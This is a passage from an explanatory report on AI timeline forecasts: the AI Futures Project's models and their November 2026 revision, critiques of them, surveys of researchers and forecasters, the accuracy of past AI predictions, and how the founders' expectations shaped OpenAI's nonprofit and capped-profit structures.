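That reply is weaker than it sounds, because subtracting 1 magnifies small errors in the early figure. A survey could easily report an uplift of 1.25x at the start when the true figure was 1.5x or 1.1x. With 1.5x, the doubling time in the survey data rises from 2 months to 2.7, and with 1.1x it falls to 1.4.

### Revenue and the full model

The revenue method assumes that customers pay for ability. Lifland and his co-authors compare the leading developer's yearly revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. They extend this relation and guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Suppose the company earns $50 billion a year now and the guess is $500 billion. If revenue grows tenfold a year, the automated coder is 12 months away. At fivefold growth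 it is 17 months away, and at threefold growth it is 25 months away.

Revenue has the advantage that accountants measure it. But a company can raise its revenue without a better model, by using more of its chips to serve customers or by changing its prices. The forecasters also expected the recent tenfold growth to slow, and used current rates of five to seven times a year. The required revenue is again a guess.

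In the full model, all three methods serve to set the same thing, the amount of effective compute an automated coder needs. The model then simulates how quickly developers get there, including the growth of their computing power and AI's own contribution to research. It also continues past the automated coder by estimating research taste, which is the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them. Each forecaster weights the methods and then adjusts the result by hand. In August their forecasts for the automated coder were:

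| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the chance that a government or the companies themselves slow it down. Lifland moved his dates later than the model's output to allow for unnoticed mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance by January 2030 to 60% because the model seemed overconfident to him.

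### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic greatly changed the forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. The chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

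The update mainly forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such an AI needs good judgement about what to research as well as the ability to code, so it is harder to build than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately make a substantial slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that a TED-AI, which would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives before 2028.

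They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
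| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Some forecasters also cite a small model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. The model assumes that better software can keep speeding up AI research without more chips, so it can't show whether that will happen.

The authors got the February date by running their model many times with different inputs and discarding every run that didn't show a 1.7x speed-up in November. Filtering runs this way is a normal way to learn from evidence, but fewer than 4 in 100 survived even in the most favourable version. This suggests that the model itself may be wrong, in which case the surviving runs match the evidence for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for the problem but reached no strong conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if the runs must match a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 too.

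Outsiders can't check the 1.7x either. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, notes that a public chart supports the finding that scores rose 1.9 times as fast, but that there is far less public evidence for METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence. If progress has doubled but AI caused only half of the extra progress, the speed-up from AI is 2/1.5, or about 1.3x. METR also recalculated the rise in scores using other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9.

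Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, no longer bases her forecasts on the brain either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she works backwards from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Computing power is still growing at its old rate, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, and the computing power for experiments has stayed on trend, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster. If such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

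### Objections to the new dates

METR's finding had convinced the economist Karthik Tadepalli, but he now has doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects to the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed on trend, because a company should give its researchers more chips to experiment with as they become more productive. In Cotra's calculation, a 2.5-fold rise in the pace of algorithmic improvement needs 6.25 times as much labour. If Anthropic also doubled its computing power for experiments relative to trend, the same rise would need only about 3.1 times as much. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments.

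He also thinks the reported uplifts are too high to believe. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or in a separate question 40% of its staff, rather than go three months without the newest coding agents. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3x.

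The forecast depends heavily on which uplift figure is used. With a five-month doubling time and a 20x target, the simple model predicts an automated coder in four months if today's uplift is 12x, as Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, and in 30 months if it is 1.3x. The 1.3x figure is probably too low, since the OpenAI researchers were comparing new models with GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped them. It also covers research as a whole, where AI helps less than it does with coding. But people seem less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

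Tadepalli's other main objection concerns what happens after AI can do AI research. In the AI Futures Model, a superhuman AI researcher then produces a TED-AI by doing more of the same research. People who expect general AI much later usually dispute this step. They think AI will need data from medicine, business and other fields that nobody can collect quickly, however good the researchers are. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings shouldn't affect this dispute. The 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028 is therefore much less secure than the forecast for an AI researcher.

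Even some people who take short forecasts seriously think this one is too short. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many people are changing their views too late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months before METR confirmed it.

### How independent the methods are

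In August all three of the AI Futures Project's methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But in the full model all three methods use the same projected growth in effective compute, so an error in that projection would move all three dates together. The same forecasters also chose the inputs. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

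The November methods overlap even more. Most rely on data about Anthropic, and two use what its staff reported about their own productivity, so agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The forecasters are also connected to each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world with many contested premises. Davidson and Cotra worked at the same grant-maker, and Davidson's 2023 model drew on Cotra's. The November update by the AI Futures Project uses one of Davidson's models and relies most heavily on an assessment by Cotra's employer. A mistake by one of them is therefore likely to reach the others, though these connections don't make any of them wrong.

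The AI Futures Project has responded by publishing its reasoning and putting the model online, where anyone can change the inputs. Its forecasters also disagree in public. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were more than two years apart, although they used the same model and largely the same evidence. When a reader pointed out that updates weren't bringing the forecasts closer together, the two agreed that this was a concern. This openness helps critics see which inputs to challenge. But changing the inputs doesn't test the model's structure, such as the step from AI research to everything else.

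Sarma and colleagues found no independent validation of the influential forecasting models. They recommend that outside institutions challenge the assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes, as people do with climate models and economic projections. It may be difficult to find reviewers who know the subject but don't belong to the forecasters' circle, and Sarma and colleagues themselves thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on their review.

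## What dates do experts give, and how accurate have such predictions been?

Few people build detailed models of AI progress, and polls of larger groups give much later dates than those models do. Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters mostly put general AI in the late 2040s, while the heads of AI companies expect it by the mid-2030s at the latest. Nobody can check these dates yet, but people have been predicting AI progress since the 1950s, and enough of their deadlines have passed to show where such predictions tend to go wrong.

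### Surveys, panels and a forecasting site

The largest survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in autumn 2023, went to people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% replied. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027. A journal published the results only in October 2025, so they look more recent than they are. When the respondents answered, the best model succeeded half the time on programming tasks that take a person three and a half minutes.

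Two earlier surveys had also asked about HLMI and full automation of labour:

| Year of survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier in that same year. The 69-year gap between these nearly identical milestones suggests that most respondents had no settled view and worked out an answer to whichever question they were asked. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of a single definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

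The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The panel includes experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), and both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI will come before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a median date of 2050 and the superforecasters gave 2047. The superforecasters' overall chance of AGI by 2047 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%.

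The panellists also predicted how important AI will be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will be as important as electricity, a 24% chance that it will be as important as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be as important as the rise of humans, which makes a 70% chance that it will be at least as important as electricity. The same experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so many of them must expect AI to transform society without passing the panel's test.

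Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, gives much earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, its forecasts for both a weaker and a stronger version of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. The stronger version requires a system to pass a long Turing test, answer exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car from instructions. This includes some physical work, which the panel's test leaves out, but a system could pass these tests and still be bad at hundreds of occupations.

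### What company leaders predict

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, a demanding standard for someone in his position.

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. In February 2026 he gave a 90% chance of such a system within ten years and said his hunch was one to three years.

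Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for more precision and argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true. The deadline is now weeks away. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is impressive evidence for the mathematical part of Amodei's description. But his list of fields also includes biology, engineering and writing, and METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them.

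In October 2025 Sam Altman announced OpenAI's target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now says it is "making strong progress" towards this goal. An AI researcher needn't be good at law or medicine, so this is not a date for AGI. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In November 2026, after the Riemann proof, he said that superintelligence had arrived.

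### Who changed their minds in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several researchers to bring their dates forward at once. Lifland and colleagues, who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, write that the report influenced them more than any other evidence.

Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development down. In 2023 he told the same interviewer that there was a 15% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, by 2030. The two forecasts describe AI differently, but both refer to AI far beyond human ability, and he now gives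 it about twice the probability in a much shorter time.

Here are the main forecasts together:

| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AGI, by the panel's test | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
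| Metaculus | About 2025 | Weaker and stronger AGI | Around 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2035 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One in three within a year |

### Why the dates are so far apart

Different definitions explain much of the spread, but not all of it. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that a TED-AI will arrive before 2028. A TED-AI should arrive later than the panel's AGI, which doesn't have to match the very best experts. Yet the panel's answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

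Some of that difference comes from the panel's extra conditions about price and agreement, and from the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows development. The project had also seen METR's report, which came out six months after the panel answered. These factors might explain a few years of the difference but can't plausibly explain more than a decade, so the two groups must also disagree about the technology.

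Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Most researchers who publish at AI conferences work on a narrow topic, and many have no special knowledge of what the largest models can do. People who forecast AI full-time know much more about that, but they are more likely to have chosen the job because they already thought general AI was close, and there is no neutral group to compare them with.

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a financial reason to predict that AGI is near. Investors will pay more for a company that may soon build it, and Anthropic has just listed its shares. But a wish to impress investors doesn't easily explain why Amodei has called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier development. Academics have an incentive to give later dates, because a wrong prediction about next year would soon embarrass them, while one about 2060 probably won't be tested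 until after they retire.

Even so, Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Experts also disagreed about November's evidence. Christiano saw a serious risk of losing control of AI within a year. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of short forecasts, looked at METR's latest tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. They give weight to different results. AI is speeding up research at one company, but it is still poor at work that nobody can score automatically. Someone who thinks the faster research will soon make AI better at such work will give an early date.

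### The early predictions

The field began with a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. They wrote that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems over the summer. This was overconfident, but much more modest than creating AI in one summer, which people often say they expected to do.

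Bolder predictions soon followed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists these among others:

| Who | Made in | Prediction | Due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 |
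| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 |

The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. It took 39 years instead of ten. The other predictions all missed their deadlines, although Minsky later said the magazine that printed his 1970 prediction had misquoted him.

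These forecasters were among the world's best-informed people on the subject. Their programs had quickly learned to prove theorems in logic and play draughts, which people find hard, and they assumed that things people find easy would be easy for machines too. Seeing, walking and understanding a child's story turned out to be much harder. Today's systems most obviously lack another skill that people hardly notice having, which is remembering what happened last week.

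A website that lists only incorrect predictions can't show how often such predictions fail. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic by collecting 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that few people will remember who made the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates hadn't yet passed.

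Two recent polls fit this pattern closely. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put HLMI 24 years away. Three years later, the panel's experts also put AGI 24 years away, and the superforecasters said 21. But researchers don't always say twenty years, since the surveys of 2016 and 2022 gave dates about 45 and 38 years away. The November 2026 forecasts don't fit the pattern either, and any forecast for 2027 can be checked soon.

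### Predictions that were too slow

Since about 2020, most of the clear mistakes have been underestimates of progress. In August 2021 paid forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best AI would solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of questions from school mathematics contests. The best score by that date was 50%.

In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI expert said 2030. An AI did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that it would happen by the end of that year, and AI experts had given 8.6%. The superforecasters had earned their title by predicting elections, wars and economic figures, where assuming that little will change usually works better than it did here.

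Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about the same contest a few years earlier. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records this as a hit for Yudkowsky, which is generous, because he thought AI would probably not win gold. The result is still evidence for his view of AI progress over Christiano's. Yudkowsky thought gold was twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result should double the odds in favour of his view over Christiano's. It should raise the odds in his favour about sevenfold over the superforecasters, who gave 2.3%. But this is only one event, and someone who already had strong reasons to trust Christiano could reasonably have continued to trust him.

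Specialists who follow the newest models closely have also underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted Anthropic's forecast for early 2027, and he may well be right about the date. But he expected AI to speed up research this year by much less than METR's report suggests. He also expected models' 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's own tasks. Redwood Research later acknowledged that the ratio was more like 20 and could be well over 100.

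In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted what METR's longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these numbers already felt much too conservative. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed its tasks by then and the companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, her January forecast appears to have been very good and her regret in March premature. One fast jump between two models had made the trend look steeper than it was.

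### Grading the loud predictions

AI Forecast Ledger tracks eleven famous public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five of them, and counted one hit and four misses. The hit was the Olympiad medal, and the misses were predictions by Geoffrey Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman. That is a poor score, but five predictions are far too few to establish a success rate, and the site picks predictions because they attracted attention.

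In 2016 Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The Ledger judges his prediction by what happened to jobs. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023, and there is still a shortage. His advice was clearly bad, but his claim about ability is harder to grade, since software did learn to match specialists at finding some diseases in some kinds of scan. Hinton treated a prediction about that one task as a prediction about the whole job, which also includes choosing which scans to do, comparing them with a patient's history and talking to other doctors.

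Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This was wrong for the software industry as a whole, though he said that October that it had come true inside Anthropic. A year later, AI was writing more than three-quarters of the production code at Google DeepMind. He was at least a year too early, but he was right about the direction when many programmers thought the idea was ridiculous.

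Altman's prediction shows how hard such grading can be. At the start of 2025 he wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. Because he wrote "may", the prediction strictly can't turn out false. The Ledger counts it as a miss, which is fair if readers took it as a forecast, but it would have been much more useful if he had given a probability.

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", has made the longest-running forecast of this kind. By 2011 he had been saying for several years that he expected human-level AI around 2028, with 2025 the single most likely year. In 2023 he repeated that there was a 50% chance by 2028. When he first made the forecast, neural networks were unfashionable and most researchers thought the date absurd. It now falls between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and those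 of Metaculus. That agreement with current forecasts is impressive, but the prediction has not yet come true, and Legg has spent much of the time since making it working to develop such AI.

### How AI 2027 has fared

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes events month by month, which makes it unusually easy to grade. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors said at the time that it was faster than their median forecast, and by the end of that year their forecasts were later still. Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own forecast as around 2030, while the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

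The dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it had moved to November 2027.

In August the group also compared the scenario with what had happened, and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. That figure combines measures with very different results. AI companies' revenue and computing power had stayed fairly close to the scenario, but coding uplift, the amount AI helps programmers, had grown far less than predicted. Coding uplift matters most to the scenario. The group explained that it now thinks AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than it believed when it wrote the scenario. It had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, and a different choice of measures would give a different percentage.

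The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. It described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and giving them most of the country's computing power. The authors acknowledge that this doesn't seem to have happened. They also expected the public to care more about AI than surveys suggest it does.

Three months later they found that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right. So between August and November, their assessment of progress against the same forecast changed from somewhat slow to somewhat fast, largely because of one report whose best evidence is secret. The forecasters are careful and publish their reasoning, but they are assessing their own forecast, and an outside group could do that more convincingly.

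Their dates have moved in both directions, which counts in their favour. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to tell which way the next revision will go, because anyone who expects to have an earlier date next month should adopt it today. Surveys of researchers have failed this test so far, since the HLMI date has only moved earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows signs of the same problem. In the nine months to May 2026, METR's longest 50% horizon more than quadrupled, but the panel's experts raised their average rating of AI's importance in 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters, who started lower, went from 7.50 to 7.89.

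### Testing the panel's own forecast

The panel also made a forecast about METR's 80% horizon, which should be settled much sooner than 2050. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. These were the median answers:

| | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
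| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR announced that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the rise that the panel had expected to take eight months had happened in three weeks.

The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, which was the long-term trend. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 by the end of 2030 means doubling about every 39 months. Together, the answers imply that progress would continue as usual for the rest of the year and then become more than five times slower. Each figure is a median, so no single expert necessarily believed both, and some may have expected a shortage of chips or money to slow progress. But it seems more likely that many of them picked a year that felt reasonable without working out the rate of progress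 it implied.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, so it must be converted to an 80% rate to compare it with the panel's forecast. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, roughly five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the newest models, their 80% horizon is now about 5.2 hours, well above what the panel expected for the end of the year. Reaching eight hours would take another 0.6 of a doubling, or two months at METR's current pace and a little over four at the old one. The experts' forecast of 2030 would then be more than three years too late. METR's tasks have changed since the spring, and the ratio may have changed with them, but only a very large error in this estimate would make the forecast correct.

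Anyone who cares more about ordinary work than about METR's tasks could still find 2030 reasonable. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI can complete real research tasks of only about 16 minutes with 80% reliability. Reaching eight hours would take almost five doublings, or one every ten months until the end of 2030, and the task length they can handle has grown slowly so far.

### What to do with this record

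No forecast of AGI has yet been confirmed, and the ones that have failed are mostly decades old. So nobody has shown that they can predict when general AI will arrive, and a good record of forecasting benchmarks or elections is only indirect evidence that someone can. The superforecasters' results on the Olympiad question show how little such a record can carry over.

In recent years forecasters have mostly given dates that were too late for AI's scores on well-defined tests and too early for AI replacing people in whole jobs. Developers can and do train AI directly for tests, but a job consists of many tasks, including some that nobody has written down, and the last few that AI can't do can delay replacement for years. It is therefore sensible to expect AI to pass a particular test sooner than experts predict, and to expect a longer wait when an executive says that AI will replace an occupation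 by next year.

General AI is harder to classify, but by the panel's test it must perform well in every desk occupation, so it resembles Hinton's prediction more than it resembles the Olympiad. That is a reason to discount very early dates. A superhuman AI researcher is closer to what forecasters have underestimated, because much of the work is code and experiments with measurable results. But research is still a whole job, which includes judging which results matter.

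Past errors also suggest how wide a forecast's range should be. Simon and Newell expected a chess champion in ten years and it took 39, about four times as long. The superforecasters of 2022 expected an Olympiad medal in 13 years and it took three, less than a quarter as long. An error of a factor of four in either direction would change the panel's 24 years to anywhere from 6 to 96, or from 2032 to 2122. Two examples can't establish the right margin, and the evidence of the past year makes the early part of that range more credible than the late part. But the panel's middle half, 2039 to 2065, looks too narrow for a group with no record of getting this kind of question right. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 should also be given a wide margin, because the project's median for an automated coder moved by two years between December and August.

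## How did founders' early ambitions shape the structure of their companies?

The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic thought general AI was possible and perhaps close, and they worried about who would control it. So years before they had much to sell, they designed their companies around its arrival, with arrangements such as a nonprofit parent, an ethics board, a cap on profits and an independent trust. Several of these arrangements have since disappeared, usually around the time the company needed money.

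### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists of expectations study what predictions about a technology do to the world before anyone knows whether they are right. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but somebody has to keep paying for it. Harro van Lente described a typical sequence in the 1990s, and he was one of the editors who surveyed the field in Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. It goes roughly like this:

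1. Someone promises that a technology will do something important.
2. The promise attracts people and money.
3. Rivals, funders and suppliers start planning around it.
4. The promise becomes a requirement, because the people who made it now have to deliver and everyone else is afraid of falling behind.

Moore's law is the usual example of a prediction that became a target. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers came to aim for that rate because each expected its competitors to meet it.

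The theory can't predict whether a promise will come true. The Expectations Network's *About the network*, a page by scholars in the field, notes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. The theory is also easy to fit to any story after the event, so it is best to examine what happened to each specific commitment.

### OpenAI's first promises

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world, and he wanted the researchers' compensation not to depend on what they built.

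In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reposted the press release the same day, and that version said AI should be as evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website says only "as possible".

The founders saw the announcement largely as a way to recruit. Musk insisted on a funding commitment of $1 billion instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others didn't. The nonprofit raised far less. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. But the announcement worked, and Ilya Sutskever, whom Google was trying hard to keep, joined as research director.

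The promise started to cost money almost immediately. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk told Greg Brockman to offer new recruits more, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

The founders also did not plan to share everything permanently. Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

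### The forecast that ended the pure nonprofit

In early 2016 Sutskever thought good ideas mattered more than big computers. By June 2017, after OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2, he told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he sent Musk and Brockman a memo called "The business of building AGI".

Sutskever's immediate request in the memo was to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. A nonprofit with a billion dollars of pledges could have paid for that, but it couldn't easily have paid for the growth he forecast. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, and OpenAI's spending on it to grow exponentially. He thought that in as little as four years there would be a real chance of "waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, if someone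 had found the right algorithm. He put the total hardware cost at less than $10 billion.

The founders were discussing a new structure the next day. Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. Within ten days Brockman proposed a for-profit from 2018 and a government project at an unspecified later date.

Much of the memo was wrong. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and OpenAI's planned spending on compute for 2026 alone is five times his estimate for the whole project. The forecast still led the founders to reorganise OpenAI, because they believed it.

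The talks then broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever replied that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which they had founded OpenAI to prevent. Musk stopped funding OpenAI, later proposed that it join Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

In a post published during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI (2024) argues that the cost of computing made a new structure necessary. The emails mostly support this, though the founders disagreed about how much they could raise without a new structure. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. The founders also considered selling a cryptocurrency, until Musk refused to support the idea and members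 of the safety team raised concerns.

### A pledge to stop and a cap on profits

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No outsider could enforce this, because OpenAI would judge both the rival's values and its chances.

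OpenAI's pledge arguably became relevant in March 2025, when Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. If OpenAI's leaders had believed this forecast, they would have had to decide whether Anthropic was ahead and whether it was safety-conscious enough for OpenAI to help it. They gave no public sign of considering either question.

Altman (2026) offers something much weaker in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) compared this document with the charter and found that the new one doesn't mention stepping aside. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but doesn't explain this change. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company has let the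 pledge lapse without withdrawing it.

The capped-profit company followed in March 2019. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those members couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

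A draft that Altman sent Musk gives a blunter reason for the change than the published post. In the draft, OpenAI said it needed many billions of dollars and had not "been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". It also said becoming an ordinary for-profit might mean giving up the mission. The published version says only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.

OpenAI said in 2019 that it would focus only on developing technology, not commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. It began selling access to its GPT-3 model the next year.

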